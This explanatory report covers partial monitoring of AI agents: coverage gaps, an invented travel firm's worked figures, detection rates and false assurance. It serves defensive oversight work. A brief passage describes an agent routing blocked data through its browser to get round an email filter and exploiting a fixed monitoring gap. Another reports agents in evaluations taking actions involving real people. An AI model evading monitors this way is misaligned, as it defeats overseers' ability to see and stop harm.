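# Partial monitoring of AI agents and the false assurance it can create

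## Why AI agents are often monitored on some platforms and not others

Partial monitoring of AI agents means recording and reviewing what agents do on only some of the platforms where an organisation runs them. It tends to arise because organisations acquire software one product at a time, and each product comes with its own records. A monitor can catch harmful actions on the platforms it covers, but incomplete monitoring may also make people feel safer than they are, and they may then behave in ways that do more harm than the monitoring prevents. Whether partial monitoring can leave an organisation worse off than no monitoring depends partly on the relative size of the benefit and the harm, and partly on how people and agents respond to it.

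### Monitoring and the controls around it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, with limited step-by-step direction. For example, an agent can send an email, read the reply and change a customer's booking as a result, whereas a chatbot only drafts the email for a person to send. A channel is the platform, tool or type of workload through which an agent acts, and one organisation may have agents in a customer-service system, a programming tool and an office suite at once. Many organisations now give agents real authority. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said that AI now handles work that would have needed a person's sign-off a year earlier.

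Monitoring means using software or people to record and review what agents do, in order to notice harmful actions and stop them. When a customer asks an agent for a refund, for example, a monitor can record the request, the agent's text, the instruction the agent sends to the payment system (a "tool call", which contains the amount and the account) and the payment system's response. A rule, a second AI model or a member of staff then compares the tool call with the firm's policy and allows it, blocks it or raises an alert. Akto, a security vendor, describes its own product similarly in *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025). Recording alone achieves less. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, 24% of respondents said their organisation requires a log entry when an agent exceeds its scope, and only 11% said it blocks the action automatically.

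Permissions differ from monitoring because they limit what an agent can reach whether or not anyone is watching. Zorz gives the example of an allow-list, a short list of the systems, data and actions open to an agent. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it holds even if the agent disregards its instructions. An inventory is a list of the agents that exist, and a named owner is a person who answers for what an agent does. An organisation can have any of these controls without the rest. It may keep a full inventory and never read a log, or watch an agent closely while letting it reach far more than its task requires. In DSIT and Home Office's official UK *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 73% of businesses restrict administrator rights and 30% monitor users. These figures concern IT in general, not agents, but they give some idea of how unevenly organisations adopt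 these controls.

Most of these controls depend on an inventory of agents, as Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains in detail. If the security team does not know an agent exists, nobody has decided which of its actions need approval, nobody can trace what it accessed or changed when something goes wrong, and nobody is likely to retire it. Permissions are a partial exception because an unknown agent still cannot open a database without credentials, but it often inherits credentials from the tool or account it runs under.

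An unmonitored agent is not necessarily dangerous. Take an agent that summarises public news each morning, holds no passwords and can write to only one folder. If the inventory lists it and the head of research is responsible for it, the firm may reasonably spend its monitoring budget elsewhere. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) allows for this judgement. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the agency advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and it distinguishes agents that do narrow, low-risk work from those with access to live systems. An ungoverned agent, by contrast, is not only unmonitored but also missing from the inventory, with no named person responsible for it. A typical example is an assistant that an employee has built and connected to their own mailbox. Because nobody has assessed its risk, the firm has no basis for deciding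 that it can safely go unmonitored.

### Why coverage ends at platform borders

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor captures, and it depends on what one counts. Its most basic limit is technical, because a platform's log records only the events that pass through that platform. The maker of a customer-service system can log what its agents do because its own servers handle the traffic, but those servers carry nothing from a coding agent on a developer's laptop. The coding agent's logs likewise contain nothing from the customer-service system. A firm that turns on all the logging its vendors supply therefore gets several separate records with gaps between them.

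Independent monitoring products can close some of the gaps, but only where someone installs them. Akto sells one product for the AI that employees use, which relies on a browser extension and a program on each computer, and another for agents that a company builds itself, which connects to the company's cloud services. Akto offers customers a common view of both, but they must install each product separately. An employee's personal laptop, or a cloud account that the IT department doesn't know about, stays unmonitored until someone sets up monitoring there.

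Staff also create agents faster than anyone registers them. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked where unknown agents had turned up, 51% of respondents named internal automation or scripting environments and 47% named language-model platforms, including plugins and custom assistants. Business software with built-in automation was named by 40%, as were workflows made by developers. A new agent in these places may not require a purchase, and without one there may be no security review or request for logs. Banning tools has limits too. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who knowingly uploads company information to an AI app of their own choosing and says "blocking access doesn't work".

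Local set-ups bypass the standard logs in another way. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to data and software. A small program called a server handles the tool's side of the connection. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on an analysis of 500 such servers by Reco, a company that sells security for AI agents. Only a little over a quarter accept connections over a network; the others run on the user's own machine. Half can execute operating-system commands directly. When an agent and its tool share one computer, their exchange need not cross the company network, and a monitor on the network will miss it. The monitor may still detect some of what the tools do, since roughly three-quarters of the servers can make outbound network calls.

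Test runs can also go unmonitored, because a team trying out an agent may build a temporary environment with its own accounts and never connect it to the logs that cover live systems. Actions in a test can still affect the outside world. According to *NCSC*, a CIR Magazine article on the agency's advice, researchers in a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026 identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cautioned in its own account of such behaviour that it had observed few events, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely they are outside testing.

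Even where a log exists, it may not show that an agent was at work. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the access-management vendor Aembit, 43% of organisations said they use shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said that agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity (Security Point Break, *AI Agent Overload*, 2026). An agent that deletes a file under an employee's name leaves the same log entry as the employee would. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in the same survey could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

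Monitoring also varies between platforms because different departments are responsible for them. The team that buys the customer-service system is rarely the team that supports programmers, and each may see the other's agents as outside its responsibility. In *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, Palmer (2026) reports that 42% of IT operations and engineering staff in one survey said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team is responsible for it.

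### How many organisations watch their agents

Surveys published in 2026 suggest that gaps in monitoring are widespread, but companies that sell monitoring tools paid for most of the surveys, and the questions vary a good deal.

The most detailed survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, for which 418 IT and security professionals answered an online questionnaire in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, funded the project and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data. Of the respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, and 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. These figures add up to 150%, so if both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half of the respondents were in both groups. The Alliance regards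 this as misplaced confidence. That is a fair reading of many cases, but an organisation that searches hard will also find more agents, and may be confident because it searches. Finding an unknown agent in the past year also doesn't establish that others remain, although the Alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents".

Palmer's figures come from the 2026 *Splunk State of Observability*, a report Cisco published in October, based on a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. Of these, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns and is accountable for monitoring AI. Cisco owns Splunk, which sells agent monitoring (Li, 2026, *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)*). Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) draws on more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents are, what those agents can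 reach or what they may do. Okta sells identity management, which it presents as part of the solution.

The wording of a survey question matters at least as much as who sponsored the survey. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A respondent who knows roughly which agents run and can look into most of them could truthfully claim visibility without being able to audit every action.

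Two sources avoid some of these weaknesses but have others. The UK government's survey is independent of vendors and uses a representative sample. It found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had cyber security practices to manage the risks, but the question covered all kinds of AI, not just agents, and fieldwork ended in December 2025. Reco used records from its own platform rather than asking managers what they believed, and found that 80% of AI tools ran without IT oversight. Its count also covers AI tools in general, and firms that use a security vendor's platform may not resemble other firms.

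These percentages support the conclusion that incomplete coverage is common, but none of them is the share of agents' actions that a monitor covers. They don't show how large the uncovered part is in a typical organisation, or how much harm occurs in it.

### An invented firm

No survey gives those quantities, so a worked example has to assume them. Ostrey is an invented travel company with agents in four channels. Customer chat answers travellers' questions and makes simple changes to bookings. A coding tool writes and runs software for the company's developers. An office assistant reads and edits documents, calendars and email for staff. The fourth channel is agents that employees have installed for themselves, which usually have the same access to company systems as the employee.

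| Channel | Share of activity | Share of expected harm | Monitored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 50% | 10% | Yes |
| Coding tool | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Office assistant | 15% | 25% | No |
| Staff-installed agents | 5% | 35% | No |

Expected harm here means the likelihood of each kind of damage multiplied by its size, added up over a year in which Ostrey monitors nothing and scaled to total 100 units. The detection rate in the two monitored channels is 80%, which means the monitor notices and stops 80% of harmful actions in time. The example assumes that this also prevents 80% of the harm. The office assistant is unmonitored but still governed, since the IT department lists it and the head of operations is responsible for it. The staff-installed agents are ungoverned. They do little of the work but account for the largest share of the harm, because each can do whatever its user can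 do and nobody has restricted that access.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who object to partial monitoring may mean that it helps less than it seems to. At Ostrey, the monitored channels hold 80% of activity, so a manager might multiply 80% coverage by 80% detection and expect monitoring to remove 64 of the 100 units of expected harm. But those channels hold only 40 of the units, so monitoring removes 32, half of what the manager expected. If nothing else changes, expected harm still falls from 100 to 68.

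They may instead mean that partial monitoring makes people overconfident. This is a claim about what people believe, so the arithmetic cannot settle it. If Ostrey's directors know that monitoring removes 32 units, they have not been misled. If they believe it removes 64, they are overconfident, but the belief does no damage until someone acts on it. The Alliance found high confidence alongside unknown agents, but this is only weak evidence for the claim because it does not compare organisations that monitor with organisations that do not. Respondents might have been just as confident with no monitor at all.

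The most serious criticism of partial monitoring is that it leaves the system less safe than no monitoring. For Ostrey, that would mean expected harm above 100 units, so monitoring would have to change behaviour in ways that add more than the 32 units of harm it removes. Employees might give agents wider access, reviewers might stop checking, or work might move to unmonitored agents. Showing that any of this happens requires evidence of how people and agents change their behaviour once a monitor is in place, not only evidence that coverage is low or that managers overestimate it.

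## What a coverage figure counts

Ostrey's monitored channels account for 80% of its agents' activity but only 40% of the expected harm. Both are correct coverage figures, because each uses a different denominator. Other denominators would give other figures.

### One firm, four figures

Suppose Ostrey's inventory lists 100 agents, with 60 in customer chat and the coding tool and 40 in the office assistant. Searches have found another 150 that staff installed for themselves. The firm also counts permissions, each of which is the right to do one thing on one system, such as read customer records or issue refunds.

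| What Ostrey counts | In monitored channels | In all channels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents it knows of | 60 | 250 | 24% |
| Permissions those agents hold | 750 | 2,500 | 30% |
| Units of expected harm | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Actions in a day | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |

Counting agents helps a firm find those that nobody is responsible for, but it gives a news summariser the same weight as an agent that can move money. Counting actions gives more weight to busy channels such as customer chat, however little damage they cause. Counting permissions comes closer to measuring what could go wrong, and a firm can do it from access records before any harm occurs, but it treats permission to read a harmless file the same as permission to delete a database.

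Harm-weighted coverage is the relevant figure for judging whether monitoring makes the firm safer. To calculate it, Ostrey multiplies the expected harm in each channel by the share of that channel the monitor sees, adds up the results and divides by total expected harm. The calculation depends on a rough estimate of harm. If staff-installed agents cause twice as much harm as Ostrey thinks (70 units instead of 35), harm-weighted coverage falls from 40% to 30%. If they cause half as much, it rises to 48%. Neither error would bring the figure close to 80%.

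A coverage figure can change with the unit counted, even within a single log. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) audits a log of 1.6 million business events for a related kind of coverage, namely whether the log contains enough past examples of a situation to justify letting an agent act in it. It found that 4.6% of recorded activity was in situations with fewer than 1,000 examples. The share rose to 12.5% when each combination of situation and action was counted separately.

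### Agents that nobody has listed

Agents that nobody knows about are also missing from the denominator. Before its searches, Ostrey would have divided 60 monitored agents by the 100 in its inventory and reported 60% coverage. After the searches found more agents, the figure is 24%, although the monitoring has not changed. A manager whose performance review depends on the percentage of agents monitored has a reason not to look for unknown ones.

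With two separate searches, a firm can estimate how many agents it has still not found. Ecologists count animals in much the same way: they catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose Ostrey's first search finds 120 staff-installed agents and its second finds 90, with 60 appearing in both. The firm then knows of 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 agents. The second search also serves as a test of the first, which had already found 60 of those 90 agents, or two-thirds. If the first search found two-thirds of all staff-installed agents, then 120 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 180. The general formula gives the same answer:

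estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both = (120 × 90) ÷ 60 = 180

About 30 agents therefore remain undiscovered, and coverage by agents is nearer 21% than 24%.

This works only if an agent missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In practice, the same agents tend to be hard to find by any method. If both searches rely on the company network, neither will find an agent on an employee's personal laptop. Suppose there are 60 such agents on top of the 180. The search results don't change, so the estimate stays at 180 when the true total is 240. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some agents are conspicuous and so turn up in both searches.

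Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one search covers cloud accounts and the other covers laptops, they will find few agents in common, and the formula gives a higher total when the overlap is smaller. The estimate is also too high when one agent appears under different names and nobody matches the two records, which is a risk where agents share accounts or act under an employee's identity. A firm gets a better estimate from searches that use different kinds of evidence, such as payment records and network traffic, across the same parts of the business. If both searches tend to miss the same kinds of agents, the result is closer to a minimum.

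### Coverage, detection and review

Coverage establishes only that a monitor can see an action. To prevent harm, the monitor must also recognise the action as harmful, and a person or system must respond in time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate things to check when outsiders examine an AI company's monitoring, because a failure in any one of them is enough to let the harm happen.

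The rates multiply. Ostrey's detection rate of 80% already combines recognition and response, so suppose that for every 100 harmful actions in the monitored channels, the software flags 90 and reviewers stop 80 of those 90. If every harmful action does equal damage, monitoring removes

40 units × 90/100 × 80/90 = 32 units.

Suppose Ostrey extends the monitor to all four channels without hiring anyone. The extra alerts overwhelm the reviewers, who stop only 20 of every 90 flagged actions. Coverage is 100% on every count, but monitoring removes only 100 × 90/100 × 20/90 = 20 units, less than it removed at 40%. To match the narrower monitoring, reviewers would have to stop at least 32 of every 90 flagged actions.

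Multiplying the rates works only if each rate applies to what got through the previous step and any average across channels is weighted by harm. If the software flagged 90% of harmful actions in customer chat but only 50% in the coding tool, the average weighted by activity would be 75%. The average weighted by harm would be 60%, because three-quarters of the harm that Ostrey monitors occurs in the coding tool.

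AI companies publish only some of these rates. They test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harmful action an agent might take. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a person, and later filters can discard some of those flagged. The share that people review therefore cannot exceed the flagging rate, which Charnock and colleagues give as above 80%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

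People can end up reading very few transcripts relative to the traffic. At Anthropic they read a few dozen a week, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A low number is not necessarily a fault, since the filters exist to remove false alarms, but it makes the quality of the filters critical. Much of this monitoring is also offline, so it examines actions after the agent has carried them out. Offline review can stop an agent from repeating a harmful action, and sometimes lets staff undo the damage, but it cannot prevent the first occurrence.

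Sampling makes the meaning of coverage even less clear, because a firm may describe a channel as monitored when the monitor reads one transcript in ten. Sampling is better suited to finding repeated misbehavior than to catching single events. If an agent misbehaves in the same way in 30 transcripts, a random sample of one in ten has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 10% if the agent does something disastrous in a single transcript.

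Computer security has a longer record of how loosely coverage and detection are related. Many security teams measure their defences against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and count a technique as covered if they have a detection rule for it. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the rules of three commercial products and found that each covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 techniques. Coverage fell to about 25% when they excluded low- and medium-risk rules, whose alerts analysts are less likely to prioritise. They also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, and found that vendors sometimes filed the same behaviour under different techniques, so two products could detect the same attack and report different coverage. They concluded that coverage of the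 catalogue is a poor measure of what a product can detect.

A covered technique may also depend on very few detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines a large public collection of rules that covers 329 techniques, 84 of them with only a single rule each. If a security team weakens one of these rules to silence false alarms, the technique may still count as covered.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the catalogue offers detection guidance for 88.3% of 333 techniques relevant to healthcare. The guidance is thinnest for the early stages of an attack. Techniques for scouting a target have an average of 0.67 data sources that could reveal them, compared with 5.0 for techniques for removing stolen data. The paper argues that attackers now put relatively more effort into the early stages, where coverage is weakest. The 88.3% also measures only what defenders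 could attempt to detect, because a hospital would still need to turn the guidance into working detectors.

### Whether 99% coverage fails over many actions

Agents take so many actions that even a small gap in monitoring may seem bound to matter. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) imagines a monitor that covers 99% of the pathways through which a system can affect the world. The chance that it covers all of 100 independent actions is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 63%. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one miss exceeds 99.99%. McCann concludes that such a monitor is "structurally inadequate for agentic workloads".

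The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish that 99% coverage achieves little, because most uncovered actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 does damage. Over 100 actions, an agent with no monitor has about a 1% chance of doing damage at least once. If a monitor covers a random 99% of actions and stops every harmful action among them, the chance falls to about 0.01%, a 99% reduction. Longer tasks carry more risk with or without a monitor, but the reduction would be almost the same over 1,000 actions. The compounding figure is the right one to use when a single uncovered action would be intolerable, as in the cases McCann has in mind, which include medical decisions and the control of infrastructure.

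99% coverage does not always remove 99% of the risk, either. Virkud and colleagues, in the slides for their paper, warn against reading the catalogue figures as "99% Coverage = 99% Secure". The monitor in the example above does so well only because it always recognises harm and its gaps fall at random.

Real gaps in monitoring are seldom random. McCann's calculation starts with 99% of pathways and treats this as 99% of actions, which would be true only if agents used every pathway equally often. It also treats each action as independent, but an agent in an unmonitored channel will usually stay there for the whole task. Suppose there are 100 tasks of 100 actions each, and 99% of the actions are covered. If the gaps are random, the 100 uncovered actions are spread over about 63 tasks. If the gap is a channel, all 100 may belong to one task, and the monitor covers the other 99 tasks completely.

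The compounding argument thus underestimates how fully most tasks are covered and overestimates coverage of a task that falls in the gap. If gaps were random, the monitor would be almost certain to see at least one step of a ten-step data theft, since the chance of missing all ten is 0.01 to the power 10. But it would see none of the steps if the gap were clustered and the theft took place in the unmonitored channel. At Ostrey, where coverage is 80%, a customer-chat agent has all ten of ten consecutive actions covered, while a staff-installed agent has none. Random gaps would give either agent an 11% chance of having all ten covered.

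Seeing a single step may not be enough to judge it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that what a step means for governance depends on the steps before it. An agent that emails a spreadsheet to a supplier may be doing its job, or it may be leaking customer records that it copied into the spreadsheet a moment earlier. A monitor that doesn't cover the system where the agent did the copying could miss the leak.

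A person or an agent can also find a gap in a fixed place and use it repeatedly. In McCann's example, a filter checks outgoing email for sensitive data, so the agent sends the data through its web browser instead. Once that has worked, it will work every time, and the gap may let through a far larger share of the harm than of the activity.

*The Two Boundaries* proposes building systems in which an agent can only request an action, and a single checkpoint performs or refuses it. Nothing the agent does within such a system can avoid the checkpoint. McCann acknowledges that most existing agent software would need rebuilding to work this way, and that the checkpoint would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The checkpoint would also have no control over agents outside the system, which at Ostrey would include the ones that staff install for themselves.

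### Gaps inside AI companies

Most of the known monitoring gaps at AI companies correspond to particular channels of agent activity. Charnock and colleagues report that an outside assessment found whole types of internal agent traffic unmonitored at Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its work on containing and monitoring internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, though it does not give a percentage or say whether "most" refers to agents, actions or risk.

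A similar gap occurred in filters against misuse, rather than in the monitoring of agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they flagged, so there were no records that might have revealed the gap. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse.

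Much less is known about other developers. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. Charnock and colleagues write that developers do not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor, although they cite OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of its traffic is not covered.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies. METR, the evaluation organisation that carried out the assessment at Anthropic, also obtained non-public information from Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use and monitor AI internally. Each company could remove or anonymise its own information, and could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release. METR considers its conclusions sound despite these terms, and notes where it thought a redaction was highly relevant to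 them. The public record is still a poor basis for ranking companies, because most of the known gaps are Anthropic's, surely in part because Anthropic let outsiders look and then published a good deal itself.

### Patterns across organisations

Some harm would go undetected even if every organisation monitored all of its own agents. For example, someone could have an agent use the same forged receipt to request one small refund from each of 500 travel companies. Ostrey's monitor, like those at the other 499 companies, would receive one ordinary-looking claim. Each monitor would have complete coverage of its own company's channels, but none could detect the fraud, because the evidence is the repeated use of the receipt across companies.

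A milder version of this problem exists inside single organisations, where a senior manager can order teams to share their data. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes failures that show up only when someone combines measures of a model's accuracy with measures of how customers use the product. Different teams usually own the two sets of measures, look at different dashboards and may have no agreed way to raise a concern with each other. The paper draws on experience with large live systems but gives no figures from them, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

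When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody with that authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules, but each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there is no central authority, and some failures emerge only at the scale of the whole population of agents. The report describes failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach" and identifies some risks that no existing body is in a position to manage. It provides an analytical framework and does not count incidents, so the size of this gap is unknown.

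Companies that supply AI models can see some of what their customers cannot, because requests from many organisations pass through their systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes attacks on customers that the company caught only by examining many requests over time, each of which may have looked harmless alone. Anthropic therefore wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which is unwelcome to customers who have arranged for it to keep none. Suppliers are also limited to seeing requests to their own models. If the refund agent used one company's model for half its claims and another's for the rest, each supplier would see 250 claims and would not know about the other half unless they shared their findings.

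## What false assurance is and how partial monitoring produces it

False assurance occurs when a safety activity, such as an inspection, an audit or the monitoring of AI agents, raises people's confidence in a system's safety more than the evidence warrants. Partial monitoring easily leads to it, because a month without alerts looks much the same whether the monitor covers everything or very little. Even an accurate coverage figure can mislead people about how safe they are.

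### Confidence without warrant

The idea comes from safety engineering. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. Rae and Alexander call this "probative blindness", after the legal term "probative", which describes evidence that helps to prove something. They argue that it appears in daily safety work as well as in accidents examined in hindsight, and they want organisations to investigate how much their current activities prove.

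Unwarranted confidence can still be correct. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) cites two safety researchers, McDermid and Rae, who could not satisfactorily explain how systems became "so safe despite inadequate and inadequately applied techniques". A director at Ostrey who is sure that the staff-installed agents are harmless this month may well be right, but the monitor on customer chat gives the director no reason to think so.

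In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk. Instead, the risk remained, and the aircraft's operators now had a document that supported their confidence.

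Such failures probably happen in part because people who set out to show that a system is safe look mainly for evidence that it is. In the podcast episode *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, Provan and Rae discuss the criticism that safety cases invite this confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave suggested calling them "unsafety cases" and using them to look for ways a system is dangerous. Rae finds the criticism a little paradoxical, since people also search for hazards in the belief that finding and controlling them makes the system safer. Defenders of safety cases add that a regulator can challenge a claim more easily when it is written down.

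Safety activities also serve purposes other than preventing harm. Rae and Provan (2019) argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* that activities meant to manage safety are primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of their purpose. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) point out in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* that a safety document may exist to get a project past an obstacle such as a contractual requirement. For example, if one of Ostrey's corporate customers insists that the firm monitor its agents, turning on the logs in customer chat may satisfy the contract. Nobody then has a commercial reason to ask about the other channels.

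Procedures that look rigorous can have a similar effect. In a companion paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander observe that safety analysts trust estimates more when they come from experts, from several people or from a formal method for combining opinions. They question whether these features justify the extra confidence.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a related weakness in safety cases for advanced AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that this literature tends to present a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but their safety argument also rests on decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing methods and accept that the researchers do not intend to write rubber-stamp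 documents. But they argue that testing at deployment is not enough without evidence from decisions made before and during development. An absence of alerts from a monitor also needs supporting evidence, particularly about how much of the expected harm lies in channels the monitor does not cover.

### Missed detections, deception and security theater

A missed detection is a single harmful action that a monitor fails to catch. Ostrey's monitor misses 20% of the harmful actions in the channels it covers, but directors who know that rate and plan for it have no false assurance. Directors can have false assurance even when the monitor misses nothing, because they may conclude too much from the absence of alerts in a month when no agent does anything harmful.

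A manager can form a false belief from an honest and accurate report by taking "no alerts" to mean "no problems". Deception differs because it requires someone who knows the truth, such as a vendor who implies that a product covers every agent while knowing that it does not. Misreading and deception sometimes occur together. Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE Systems had not told its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved, and *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes the review's remark that this raised "question marks about the prevailing ethical culture" at the company.

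The security writer Bruce Schneier uses "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His example, quoted in Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009), is the guard in an office lobby who looks at visitors' photo ID, although nobody has explained how having an ID makes a visitor less dangerous. Partial monitoring at Ostrey is different because it removes 32 of the 100 units of expected harm, but a useful measure can still make people overconfident.

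Reassurance can be valuable in itself when people are more afraid than the danger justifies. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an article on Schneier's website, argues that airport checkpoints before 2001 did little to prevent hijackings, but that many people would not have flown without them. This is a reasonable defence of a measure when the main problem is public fear, but a poor one for reassuring Ostrey's directors about the channels that account for most of the firm's expected harm.

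### Every precaution is also a message

In *False Sense of Security*, the risk-communication consultant Sandman (2018) explains that even a good precaution can create false assurance. People who know about a precaution feel safer, so other precautions seem less necessary to them. This is partly justified, because a precaution that works does reduce the need for others. But the increase in how safe people feel may not match the increase in how safe they are.

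If people's feeling of safety rises more than their actual safety, they have a false sense of security. If it rises less, they have what Sandman calls a false sense of insecurity, and may spend money on protection they do not need. Ostrey's directors would have a false sense of security if they believed that monitoring removed 64 units of expected harm, and a false sense of insecurity if they believed it removed only 10. Sandman expects a false sense of security to matter most when a hazard is serious and several precautions are available, none very effective alone. AI agents fit that description fairly well, since a firm can combine monitoring with limits on permissions, an inventory and named owners.

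A precaution may also have the opposite effect and make people more careful. Buying a burglar alarm can convince a household that burglary is a serious risk, and the household may then lock its windows more carefully. Sandman attributes this to a desire to be consistent, and writes that studies have repeatedly found that people who take one precaution against flu are more likely to take others. Some of that pattern surely arises because cautious people take more precautions of every kind. Still, a firm that starts monitoring customer chat may become more concerned about its other agents and begin monitoring them too.

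Claims that a precaution creates false assurance also deserve some skepticism. Sandman notes that people who say a precaution creates a false sense of security usually disliked it already. Supporters of a rule rarely raise the possibility. California, for example, repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves partly on the ground that gloves led to careless handling. Companies that sell wider monitoring of AI agents benefit when customers distrust narrower monitoring. Their warnings may be correct, but they need the same evidence as any other claim.

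### What a month without alerts is worth

We can calculate how much confidence should rise after a quiet month. Suppose that each month there is a 20% chance that one of Ostrey's agents has a serious problem, and that there is never more than one. The chance that the problem is in a given channel is proportional to that channel's share of expected harm, given earlier, so there is a 40% chance that it is in a monitored channel. If it is, the monitor has an 80% chance of catching it. There are no false alarms, so a month without a problem is always quiet.

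Imagine 1,000 such months. In 800 there is no problem, and all 800 are quiet. In the other 200 there is a problem, which lies in a monitored channel 80 times, and the monitor catches 64 of those. That leaves 136 quiet months with a problem and 936 quiet months in total. After a quiet month, the chance that a problem exists is therefore

136 ÷ 936 = 14.5%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same result. If a problem exists, the chance of a quiet month is 1 − (0.40 × 0.80) = 0.68, so the revised probability is (0.20 × 0.68) ÷ (0.20 × 0.68 + 0.80 × 1), or 14.5%.

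A reader who puts a different coverage figure into the calculation will draw a different conclusion from the same quiet month:

| Coverage the reader assumes | Problems caught, out of 200 | Quiet months with a problem | All quiet months | Chance of a problem after a quiet month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (share of harm) | 64 | 136 | 936 | 14.5% |
| 80% (share of activity) | 128 | 72 | 872 | 8.3% |
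| 100% (every channel) | 160 | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |

A month without alerts is evidence of safety, so a director who kept the estimate at 20% would be too pessimistic. But the evidence only supports lowering it by 5.5 percentage points, and it is easy to lower it too far. A director who uses activity coverage lowers it by 11.7 points, more than twice as much as the evidence supports, and one who assumes full coverage lowers it by 15.2.

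A quiet month is reassuring only about the monitored channels, where the chance of a problem falls from 8% to 1.7%. The combined chance for the unmonitored agents, which are the office assistant and the staff-installed agents, rises slightly from 12% to 12.8%. The rise comes from assuming there is at most one problem, so evidence that it is not in one place makes it a little more likely to be in another. If problems arose independently in each channel, the chance for the unmonitored agents would stay at 12%.

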